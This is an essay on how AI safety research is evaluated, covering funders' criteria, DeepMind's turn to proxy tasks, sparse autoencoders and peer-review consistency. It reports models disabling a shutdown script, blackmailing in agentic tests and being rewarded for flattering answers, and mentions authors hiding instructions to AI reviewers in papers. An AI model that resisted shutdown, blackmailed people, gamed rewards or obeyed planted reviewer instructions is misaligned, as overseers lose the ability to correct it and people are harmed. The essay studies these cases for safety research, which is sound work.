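Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, published six considerations for its 2026 call on trustworthy AI: fit with its research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. To assess potential impact, its staff and outside reviewers ask whether success would advance the science and whether there is a plausible argument that the work would reduce risks from frontier AI. Applicants have to supply that argument, but they don't need anyone who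 has committed to using the work.

The foundation also lists common reasons why proposals fail. One is offering a new test or benchmark without good reason to believe that it measures what it should. Its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), asks for three properties:

- Construct validity: the test measures the safety property it is named after.
- Predictive validity: its results predict how a model behaves in deployment.
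- Robustness to optimisation: the test stays informative after developers start training models to do well on it.

These criteria would have caught several of the problems with safety benchmarks described earlier, such as a test on which a program that always answers "unsafe" beats real models. Predictive validity also connects the judgement to deployment, through how well a test predicts real behaviour. This is separate from whether anyone uses the test, since developers can adopt one that predicts nothing and may not yet use one that predicts well. Schmidt Sciences is asking for the evidence that would make a test worth adopting.

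Another common failing is not stating what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. The lessons from failure matter a great deal for long shots, because most of them fail, and a failure is more useful if it rules out an approach.

The foundation welcomes long-term work. One of the agenda's three aims covers the oversight of systems that outperform their human supervisors, and the foundation most wants ambitious projects costing $1 million to $5 million or more. A narrower pilot, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, has also offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models.

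The US National Science Foundation judges projects in all the sciences on two criteria: intellectual merit, which is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are its potential benefits to society. Those benefits can include teaching, public engagement and practical use, so a project on probes could do well on broader impacts by training students, even if no company used the probe. The Alignment Project's "actionable" criterion is narrower because it concerns what happens to the findings.

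### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network computes its answers. In a talk published in December 2025, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why it had turned to problems on which it could measure progress. The new approach has roughly five steps:

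1. Work out what would have to happen for very capable AI to turn out well. This is the theory of change.
2. Choose an important goal along the way, which the team calls a North Star. One example is making future models believe that they are not in a test, so that the test shows how they would really behave.
3. Find a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models, such as suppressing a current model's awareness of tests. If success wouldn't make them more confident that they are getting closer to the goal, they need a different task.
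4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or steering its activations. Develop a new method only if these don't work.
5. Keep looking for ways in which the task could mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly because the test models openly write "I should lie now", and then miss a model that deceives more carefully.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after two weeks whether they have found anything. They then look for an objective task that confirms the finding. If they can't find one, they try another approach or problem.

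Nanda's main example is the steering experiment in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where features from a sparse autoencoder did no better than simpler directions calculated from pairs of sentences. Nanda attributed the model's perfect score solely to its recognising the tests, whereas Anthropic also saw a real improvement. The example is therefore good evidence for trying simple methods, but weaker evidence that the model was hiding bad behaviour.

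Another investigation, by the DeepMind team itself, needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish the mathematics problems it was solving. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and accept the shutdown had confused it, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

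Research can succeed on a proxy task without being used in a deployed system. The shutdown experiment, for example, answered a question about Gemini's behaviour but did not add a safeguard to a product. Nanda distinguishes work on proxy tasks from applied interpretability, which aims to solve a present-day problem such as monitoring for misuse. Google's probes against cyberattacks are an example of applied work.

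Practical use influences the team's choice of methods. Each layer of complexity adds settings to adjust and places for bugs, which matters especially in a running service. The researchers also think people are unlikely to use a method that is too complicated. They deny changing course to prove their value to Google and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the team's arguments don't depend on it.

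### What happened with sparse autoencoders

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason for the change. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that supplied some of the directions in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. Leaving out a constant, the combination looks like this:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

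Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction that stands for one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. The number of features, m, can be very large, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any particular token. Ideally, a person could look at the few nonzero strengths and see what the model is representing.

Researchers compared sparse autoencoders by sparsity, or how few features are active at once, and by how much is lost in the reconstruction. They can measure that loss by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model and seeing how much worse it predicts text. A better sparse autoencoder loses less with the same number of active features.

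In the first half of 2024 the DeepMind team improved these scores, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much from it. A perfect reconstruction with readable features would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error was good for, or how small it had to be before the method became useful.

The team then tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected a classifier based on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, and they did less well than simple steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to change. There were exceptions, including one study in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

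They did much better when researchers didn't know what to look for. They revealed, for example, that models have internal features that represent whether the model knows facts about a particular person or thing. They also helped investigators find a goal other researchers had secretly trained into a model. That result needs some caution, because the investigators' data included a few obviously suspicious training documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a clever search for those documents, which might not exist in a real case.

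The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for exploration but didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into them, so it reduced its own work on them.

Researchers need to do more than choose a measurable target, since reconstruction error was measurable too. A reviewer could correctly accept a paper that achieved a lower error than all earlier methods, because its claim would be true and new. The method could still perform worse than a simple probe on the task somebody wanted it for.

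### Whether proxy scores displace understanding

Some interpretability researchers think that judging work by its practical use will make the field worse at explaining models. Looking inside a model takes extra computing power and specialised tools. If methods that do this also had to beat a simple prompt on a practical task, the field would gradually drop those that explain something without raising the score, even if the explanations would have become valuable later.

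One critic thinks researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving a chosen score, and gives the example of a tool that uses a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. The tool's developers acknowledge that they can't trace which part of the activations produced which part of the description, and that the description may include things that aren't in the activations. Such a tool might still raise a score on a monitoring task, but it would provide little understanding, and a company relying on it might investigate suspicious thoughts that the model never had.

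Nanda's team rejects this choice because a proxy task can itself test understanding. One such task is finding a goal that was secretly trained into a model. Another is using an explanation of a model to predict the effect of a change, then making the change to check the prediction. The team also wants some researchers to continue with basic science and ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to choose a project should probably pick something more practical.

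This answers part of the objection. The team requires comparison with simpler baselines mainly for new methods. An explanation only has to make non-obvious predictions that turn out to be right, so it doesn't have to outperform a prompt. But the team also believes that interpretability currently contributes to safety mostly through methods, because detailed facts about today's models may not apply to later ones. If so, most projects would still face the comparison that worries the critic.

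If much of the knowledge about current models carries over to later ones, dropping an explanation because it has no immediate use could be a serious mistake, but if little does, the team is right to ask what a method can do. The broader objection, that nobody can foresee how a real breakthrough will come to be used, applies to funders as well.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic did the steering work that Nanda admires, but it uses proxy tasks differently. Its researchers start with an interesting question, such as why a model recognises tests, and try many tools until they understand what is going on. An objective task is often useful at the end to confirm the finding, but Lindsey doesn't find such tasks very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

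Nanda's team regards this group as unusually successful at exploratory work and doesn't expect most researchers to do as well with so few restrictions. The two teams disagree mainly about when to apply the test. Both want research to be tied in some way to an objective result, and they accept that curiosity can lead to one.

OpenAI ties much of its own alignment research to building and deploying models. It favours iterative deployment, which means increasing a model's abilities gradually and strengthening the safeguards along the way, because this shows what works in practice. But it also pays for outside research that doesn't have to fit this process. On 19 February 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026), it announced a contribution of about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project.

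OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two main reasons for supporting such research. Independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit "any one organization's roadmap". They can also pursue research based on different assumptions, which may become more valuable if today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

By this reasoning, a lack of interest from OpenAI's engineers is a poor reason to reject an outside project, since the money is partly meant for ideas they aren't pursuing. Not every unused idea deserves support, though, and OpenAI left the job of judging which ones might work to the existing selection process, which it says it did not influence. The grant is about a fifth of the fund, so it was a substantial contribution to work that OpenAI may never use.

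### The criteria side by side

| Funder or laboratory | Who judges | When | Is use required? | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | The institute, an expert panel and possibly other funders | Before; delivery also checked during and after | No, but applicants describe a pathway | Funded, including theory |
| Challenge Fund | The institute | Before; progress checked during | No, but applicants need a clear pathway | Main focus on pressing security problems |
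| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Its own staff | Before | No | One of two motivations, with a high bar for entirely new approaches |
| Coefficient Giving in 2026 | Mostly one or two staff members per grant | Before | No published requirement | Funded, while one team plans for powerful AI within a few years |
| Schmidt Sciences | Staff and outside reviewers | Before | No, but applicants argue that the work would lower risk | One of three aims |
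| National Science Foundation | Staff and outside reviewers | Before | No, but benefits to society count | Basic research is a large part of its work |
| Nanda's team at Google DeepMind | The researchers themselves | During, with early checks | No, but a proxy task should confirm the finding | Needs a test on today's models |
| Lindsey's team at Anthropic | The researchers themselves | Mostly towards the end | No | Curiosity leads, and a task often confirms the result |
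| OpenAI's grant to outside researchers | The Alignment Project's reviewers | Before | No | A main reason for the grant |

None of these funders or laboratories makes adoption a condition of support. Such a requirement would be hard to apply in advance, because a company can't promise to use a method that doesn't exist yet. It could promise to try the method, and a funder could give some credit for that promise without requiring one from theorists.

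The Alignment Project has the most detailed reporting rules of these programmes, but it formally reviews a project when it ends, which may be years before anyone uses the result. A funder could contact grant holders and likely users again two or five years after a project ends, much as Britain's national assessment of university research rewards documented uses of older work. This would cost little compared with a £450,000 grant, and after a few rounds the funder would have some evidence on whether the pathways its reviewers found convincing had led to use.

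## Peer review compared with evidence of use

Funders judge research before anyone has done it, whereas conference reviewers have the finished paper in front of them and can look for mistakes.

### What reviewers judge

The conference NeurIPS (2026) gives its reviewers four criteria:

- Quality: the work is technically sound, its evidence supports its claims, and the authors are honest about its weaknesses.
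- Clarity: readers can follow the paper and find the information they need. The best papers let an expert reproduce the results.
- Significance: the results matter to the community, and other researchers or practitioners are likely to use them or build on them.
- Originality: the work offers new insights, which can come from evaluating an existing method as well as from inventing one.

Significance is the peer review criterion closest to evidence of use, but a reviewer's rating of it is a prediction, usually by someone who has no say in what a company deploys. A paper can also rate well on significance when other researchers are the only people likely to build on the result.

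Authors choose a type for their paper, and reviewers apply the criteria differently to each type. A "Use-Inspired" paper has to address a need that people outside the conference's community already have. Reviewers should accept unusual real-world data in such a paper and may give credit for an idea that is simple to apply. A theory paper needs no experiments. A "Negative Results" paper has to contradict a common belief and analyse why the belief is wrong, but doesn't have to offer a remedy.

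Under these rules, a paper could be accepted for showing that a popular safeguard does nothing. Showing that the safeguard works slightly less well on a larger model would probably not be enough, because few people would find this surprising, even though a developer about to use the safeguard would want to know.

### What reviewers can check

Reviewers have little time for each paper. NeurIPS (2026) gave them four weeks for its 2026 conference, from 29 May to 25 June. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that ICLR reviewers wrote about four reviews each on average that year, and that one NeurIPS reviewer had eight papers. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques, points out that reviewers are unpaid and that many review only because they have submitted papers of their own.

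*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large conference, required reviewers in 2026 to read the main body of each paper but not the appendices. Appendices can contain what a user needs to know. For example, an appendix to *Inoculation Prompting*, which went to ICLR, includes the finding that a short system prompt could bring back the suppressed behaviour. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a proof, even in theory papers.

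Peer reviewers miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. This is only one experiment, and the flaw may have been hard to spot, but it suggests that acceptance is weak evidence that a paper has no serious errors.

Even a careful reviewer can't check some other facts. Kramár and colleagues report that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read every prompt. A reviewer can ask how they calculated this but can't inspect Google's servers, or look through the real traffic behind the false-alarm rates to see whether the sample is typical. Reviewers also finish too early to see whether the method fails six months after release.

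### When two committees judge the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, tested how far a decision depends on who makes it. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. They re-examined the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how each selected paper went to two sets of reviewers, who didn't know that a second copy existed.

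| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. The estimate for 2014 is rough because the sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that another committee would also have accepted at between 38% and 62%. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable, which may have increased disagreement between the committees.

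In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. A single acceptance is therefore evidence in a paper's favour, but much weaker evidence that the paper is one of the best. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three.

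Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers. The organisers later showed both sets of reviews to the senior people who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the replies, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. Papers outside the experiment had only one committee to find such flaws.

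Cortes and Lawrence also examined why reviewers of the same paper give it different scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

After correction for leniency, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). About half of that variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers didn't share. These opinions could reflect a reviewer's taste, special expertise or mistakes.

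More agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. To see whether the reviewers had chosen well, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores with the papers' citation counts after seven years. Scores and citations were not significantly correlated among the 414 accepted papers (0.05). This may be partly because these papers had all scored fairly well, and correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

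They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the strongest. They also warned that citations don't measure adoption in industry, so this result can't show how well reviewers predict use. An engineer would still be wrong to dismiss a safety method just because one conference rejected the paper describing it.

### More papers and artificial reviewers

The conferences have grown much larger since then. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025, and ICML went from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ACL Rolling Review, a review system for papers on language processing, receives more good-faith papers in some cycles than it can handle, its organisers say in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

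*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) explains that growth has forced the conference to recruit less experienced reviewers and has made reviewing noisier. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising a score just to end a discussion with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private.

It is less clear whether reviews have become worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reviews contained, how far authors could act on them, and how clearly reviewers tied their comments to the paper. The study sampled about 1,000 reviews from most years of three large venues and found no consistent decline in the median. Its combined score agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings, but it mostly reflects whether a review looks useful, and a detailed, well-organised review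 can still miss the central error. Kuznetsov and colleagues also note that if the share of bad reviews stays the same while the number of papers grows, more people will receive a bad review and complain about it.

Reviewers also use language models, sometimes against the rules. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some ICML reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed them for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review. The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates. But in a voluntary survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to using one in a way it prohibited. The trial therefore shows that the choice of policy mattered little, but not how much worse a review is when a model writes it.

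Peer reviewers sometimes miss even errors that anyone could check. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, found at least 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of the 4,841 it examined. A false reference doesn't mean that a paper's experiments are wrong, but references are far easier to check than experiments.

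### Why acceptance did not expose weak defences

Many published defences against the misuse of language models have failed under later, stronger testing. The reviewers who accepted these papers didn't necessarily make a mistake. If a defence was tested against every attack known at the time and stopped nearly all of them, a paper that claimed only that was correct, and a reviewer could properly accept it. But a company needs the defence to work against people who have studied it and are trying to get around it.

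A reviewer could try to break the defence, but that is a research project, and the reviewer has several other papers to read that month. The authors know the defence best, but they might lose the publication if they found a successful attack. Once the paper is in the proceedings, the committee has no further reason to look at it.

Use can reveal such a weakness because it exposes the defence to real attackers, but only if somebody notices the attacks that succeed. A company can count the attacks its filter stopped, but the ones it missed may look like ordinary conversations in the logs. A defence can therefore remain in use long after attackers have learned to defeat it.

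### What peer review adds

A company that reports on its own safeguard is judging something it paid for. Most conference reviewers have no such stake. NeurIPS bars people from reviewing a paper if they are a relative or close friend of an author, were an author's doctoral supervisor or student, or have co-written a research paper with an author in the past three years.

These rules are especially useful in AI safety because so many people in the field know each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who share funders, offices and homes, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Language-processing researchers complained to colleagues that newcomers to interpretability often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. An outside reviewer is more likely than an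 insider to know the older method.

Outsiders may also question an interpretation that everyone in the group finds natural. Transformer quotes a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compares research on scheming with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, where researchers' hopes affected what they thought they saw. It takes the risk of scheming seriously and therefore calls for stricter evidence for it.

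Adoption can spread through the same connections, as it seems to have done with inoculation prompting. The connections helped a promising method into use, but they would also help a poor method from the same circle. When a method spreads this way, a favourable review from a stranger is better evidence of its quality than adoption is, even if the stranger knows less about production.

Reviewers can also improve a paper before other people rely on it. In the sample Kuznetsov and colleagues studied, an average review contained four or five requests, such as asking for more details or an explanation of an experiment. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and NeurIPS publishes them for all accepted papers, so anyone who wants to use a method can read what the reviewers doubted and how the authors answered. When a company drops a method after an internal trial, outsiders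 usually don't learn about the trial at all.

### When companies decide what researchers may publish

Researchers can also use conferences to present results that their company would prefer not to advertise, but only if the company lets them submit. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish, as the companies turned their research into products.

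A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances. In another account, a former researcher said claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Researchers may also avoid a project if they expect the company won't let them publish it.

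These accounts come from former staff of one company, and that company has also published unflattering material, including its explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well protected from commercial pressure there, though he suspected such protection would be harder to maintain now.

If the accounts of companies holding back papers with bad news are right, peer review can't fully correct the problem. The published research will look too favourable even if reviewers judge every paper they receive fairly. Evidence of use has the same weakness, usually to a greater degree, because the company also decides which trials and failures to mention.

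### The two standards side by side

| | Peer review | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Direct evidence on whether the results support the claims, weak evidence on practical value | Good evidence that a method is practical, indirect evidence that it lowers risk |
| Reliability | Two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers | High if records name the method and model, low if the claim is vague |
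| Speed | About four months at NeurIPS in 2021 | Weeks for some training methods, many years for some theory |
| Independence | Reviewers have no direct stake, and conferences exclude close contacts | The adopter usually reports on itself |
| Openness | Papers are public, and often the reviews are too | The company decides what to disclose |
| Ease of gaming | Possible through collusion, selective experiments or hidden instructions to AI reviewers | Easy with vague claims, harder if an outsider checks the records |

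The slowness of peer review matters less than it seems to, because researchers can post a preprint on the first day and engineers can try the method while the committee is still reading. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere, but engineers have to wait that long only for the committee's opinion.

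People game peer review. NeurIPS now relies less on reviewers' bids for papers, because some reviewers had used them to help their friends. Some authors hide instructions in their papers that tell a language model to write a favourable review. The organisers of ICML and NeurIPS have also hidden instructions in papers, to catch reviewers who paste the papers into a chatbot, and ICML identified hundreds, The Scientist reports.

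Exaggerating the use of safety research is simpler than colluding in peer review. A company can run a new method on a small part of its training and announce that the method "informs" its work. An auditor with access to the training records could expose this fairly easily, whereas collusion between two reviewers may leave no trace.

### Three cases, two verdicts

The Gemini probes probably look better when judged by their use than they would to a reviewer who cares most about originality. Google had already deployed probes when the paper appeared as a preprint in January 2026, so no later conference decision could have influenced the launch. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that another group had already proposed taking the highest average over a sliding window. Machine learning researchers have also long combined a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more. A strict reviewer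 could reasonably call the selected design a modest combination of known parts.

The work would do better under the criteria for Use-Inspired papers, which allow new combinations of existing methods that fit a real need. The reviewer would still have to worry about soundness despite the deployment, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Google's data.

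ICLR accepted Tan and colleagues' paper on inoculation prompting, and Anthropic reports using the technique to train Claude, so peer review and evidence of use both favour it. During that year's ICLR discussion period, somebody released the names of many authors and reviewers, and some reviewers then received threats or offers of collusion. ICLR reset the scores to what they had been before the authors replied, and assigned new senior reviewers to infer how the discussions would have ended. It found that reviewers' opinions had affected acceptance in much the same way as in earlier years, so there is no particular reason to distrust the decision to accept this paper.

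But the reviewers mainly judged experiments in which models learned from examples, while Anthropic used the technique in reinforcement learning. Neither the reviews nor Anthropic's use of it shows whether the released models have the sensitivity to similar prompts that Dubiński and colleagues found, so the two endorsements together are less reassuring than they seem.

Sparse autoencoders are a line of research, so the acceptance of one paper could not settle how good they are. Some of the work was sound and new by the usual measures, and Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who checked only for publication and adoption would have rated it well on both.

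Google DeepMind's comparisons with simpler methods were more informative than either peer review or evidence of use. Nanda described them in a talk that no committee had reviewed, but a conference reviewer could have asked for the same comparisons. The weakness was therefore partly that researchers and reviewers had not come to expect them.

The negative findings might have made a good NeurIPS paper under the 2026 rules, since they contradicted the team's expectations and changed its plans. The team didn't need a conference to act on them, but peer review could have helped outsiders decide whether the findings applied to other models and tasks.

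### Ways to combine them

A combined system could start with review for soundness alone. The journal PLOS One does this, checking whether work is technically correct and leaving readers to judge its importance. Beygelzimer and colleagues invite debate about doing the same at NeurIPS, without endorsing it. Reviewing only for soundness would remove much of the disagreement about taste, and careful replications would no longer be penalized for being unoriginal.

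Cortes and Lawrence suggest a less drastic change, in which reviewers rate clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and the committee decides how to combine the ratings. At present, two reviewers may agree that a paper is careful but unoriginal, yet one accepts it and the other rejects it, and their overall scores don't show that they agree. AISTATS, a smaller machine-learning conference, already asked for separate assessments of soundness, significance and novelty in 2026.

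Neither change would make reviewers find more errors, but if they spent less time debating importance, they could use some of that time to check appendices and code. Language models may also help. In the experiment with the inserted flaw, GPT-4 could identify certain flaws, and the journal TMLR has since used language models to look for errors in submissions. A person would still have to check what the models find.

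Outsiders should then repeat the most important experiments. *Position* proposes a track for refutations and critiques where such work could be published. A funder could also pay a separate team to try to break a defence against misuse and publish the outcome either way. The team should receive the same fee whether it succeeds or fails, so that it has no reason to exaggerate a small weakness or stop looking early.

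A year or two after publication, the authors could report evidence of use in a dated note, including which developers had tried the method, in which models, and whether they had kept it. The reasons for dropping a method would be especially useful. If a developer stopped using a probe because it flagged too many harmless conversations, knowing this could save a smaller company months of work. Developers won't always want to share this information, but when they do, an outside auditor could confirm it.

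Different people should answer the different questions:

| Question | Suitable judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the results support the claims? | Researchers with no stake in the method | Before or soon after publication |
| Do the results hold up elsewhere? | A separate team with its own funding | In the following months |
| Can a product use the method at a reasonable cost? | Engineers who run similar systems | During a trial |
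| Does anyone use it, and how? | An auditor with access to the company's records | After release, and again for later models |
| Does it reduce harm? | Evaluators with data on incidents and side effects | Once enough people have used it |

Averaging the results of peer review and evidence of use would be a mistake, because two methods with the same average can call for different responses. Suppose one method scores 9 out of 10 for soundness and 1 for use, and another scores 1 for soundness and 9 for use. Both average 5. Somebody should find out why no developer has tried the first method. The second needs testing immediately, because it is already in products without good evidence to support it.

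In an emergency, such as when people are already using a model to plan attacks, a company shouldn't wait four months for peer review before installing a promising filter. It can install the filter and submit the evidence for review at the same time, provided it is prepared to change or remove the filter if reviewers find a serious flaw.

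## The argument for judging by deployment, and the objections

A funder with money for one more grant can't always satisfy both peer reviewers and engineers. The argument for giving priority to use has four premises:

1. People do AI safety research to reduce harm from real systems.
2. The research does this only if someone who builds, tests or governs those systems acts on it.
3. Evaluators can observe or forecast that action well enough to rely on it.
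4. Rewarding research for its path to such action improves the research that gets done.

So evaluators should judge safety research by its path to deployment.

The first two premises are hard to deny for some research. An attacker can hijack an AI agent only after somebody has connected it to tools and data and given it permissions. A paper about this attack protects nobody until the people who run such agents change how they set them up. These premises fit other research less well. The last premise concerns incentives and needs its own evidence.

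### Understanding, and research against deployment

One objection to the first premise is that understanding is valuable in itself. People may want to know how a neural network works for the same reason they want to know how stars form. That is a good reason to do the research, but a foundation that has set money aside to prevent catastrophes can still ask how the research would help prevent them. The premise therefore holds for research funded as safety work, though not for everything safety researchers do.

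Critics who defend understanding in this field rarely claim that it would be worth having even if it never helped anyone. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the turn to proxy tasks at Google DeepMind, describes the older, more ambitious programme as a bet that understanding neural networks would eventually be useful, though nobody could specify how in advance. Someone who makes this bet accepts that usefulness matters and doubts only that anyone can forecast it.

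Research that argues against deployment is a harder case. Some researchers think people could never reliably control an AI far more capable than themselves, and are trying to prove this formally. If they are right, the proper response is not to build such a system. Their work would then have prevented harm without being used in any product.

This is consistent with the premise, because the aim is still to reduce harm, but it conflicts with the conclusion if "path to deployment" means a path into a product. An evaluator who counted only adoption by developers would also give those developers power over their critics, since a company could lower a critic's score by ignoring the work. The standard should therefore cover decisions about deployment, including decisions not to deploy.

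Even then, an evaluator shouldn't count only the decisions that changed, because a good test usually changes nothing. Suppose a company plans to release a model that has a 2% chance of a serious hidden flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth 5 units to society, and releasing a flawed one costs 100. Without a test, the expected value of the release is

0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9

With a perfect test, the company releases the model only if it is sound, and the expected value is 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. The test is worth 2 units before anyone runs it. But in 49 cases out of 50 the model passes and the company releases it, as it would have done without the test. Asking whether the company would have held the model back after a bad result is therefore fairer than asking whether the actual result changed its decision.

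### A negative result, a theorem and a new failure

The second premise requires someone who builds, tests or governs AI systems to act on the research. Three kinds of result make this premise harder to defend.

Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders often performed worse than simpler tools. Researchers responded to this negative result by moving their time to other methods, and no product had to change. If the finding reduces harm, it will be because those researchers produce something better with the time they saved.

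*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a near-impossibility theorem about training a model on a proxy for the real goal, such as users' ratings. A developer would like a guarantee that higher ratings never come with a worse model. If the model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, that guarantee holds only if the proxy ranks every possible mixture exactly as the real goal does, or if one of the two measures gives every mixture the same score.

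An invented example shows how strict this is:

| Kind of answer | Real value to the user | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Flattering but vague | 1 | 1.8 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The ratings put the three kinds of answer in the right order, but training on them would favour the worse of the following two models. The first is correct 60% of the time and useless the other 40%, so its real value and its rating are both 1.2. The second always flatters, which gives it a real value of 1 and a rating of 1.8.

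Developers can't deploy this theorem in a system. A company could learn from it to stop looking for a perfect reward and to limit how hard it trains on an imperfect one, but it couldn't work out from the theorem where to set that limit.

The blackmail tests demonstrated a new failure. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so after a small change to the prompt. Anthropic later used such scenarios to find gaps in Claude's training, so this result meets the premise. It may also have worked as a public warning. Someone who reads about it and decides not to let an AI agent manage their email has reduced a risk without building, testing or governing anything, so the premise is false if taken literally.

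Results can also reach systems through later research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where studies of how networks work led to better networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace a network's decisions back to its input, and used it to find a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to improvements in an alternative type of model.

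These cases show that research can reach deployed systems through later research, but most of them made models more capable rather than safer. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique, warns that successful interpretability could also help capabilities. Later use therefore does not automatically count in favour of a safety result.

An obvious repair is to widen the definition of use. How well this works depends on how far the definition goes:

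| Result | Used to build, test or govern a system? | Any influence at all? | Bears on a decision about a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders often lose to simpler tools | Not directly | Yes | Yes: which tools to use in the next audit |
| An imperfect reward can nearly always mislead | No obvious case | Yes | Partly: how far to trust a reward in training |
| Models resort to blackmail in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes: what access to give an AI agent |

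If any influence counts as use, the premise becomes true but useless. Every cited paper has influenced someone, so judging by use would amount to counting citations.

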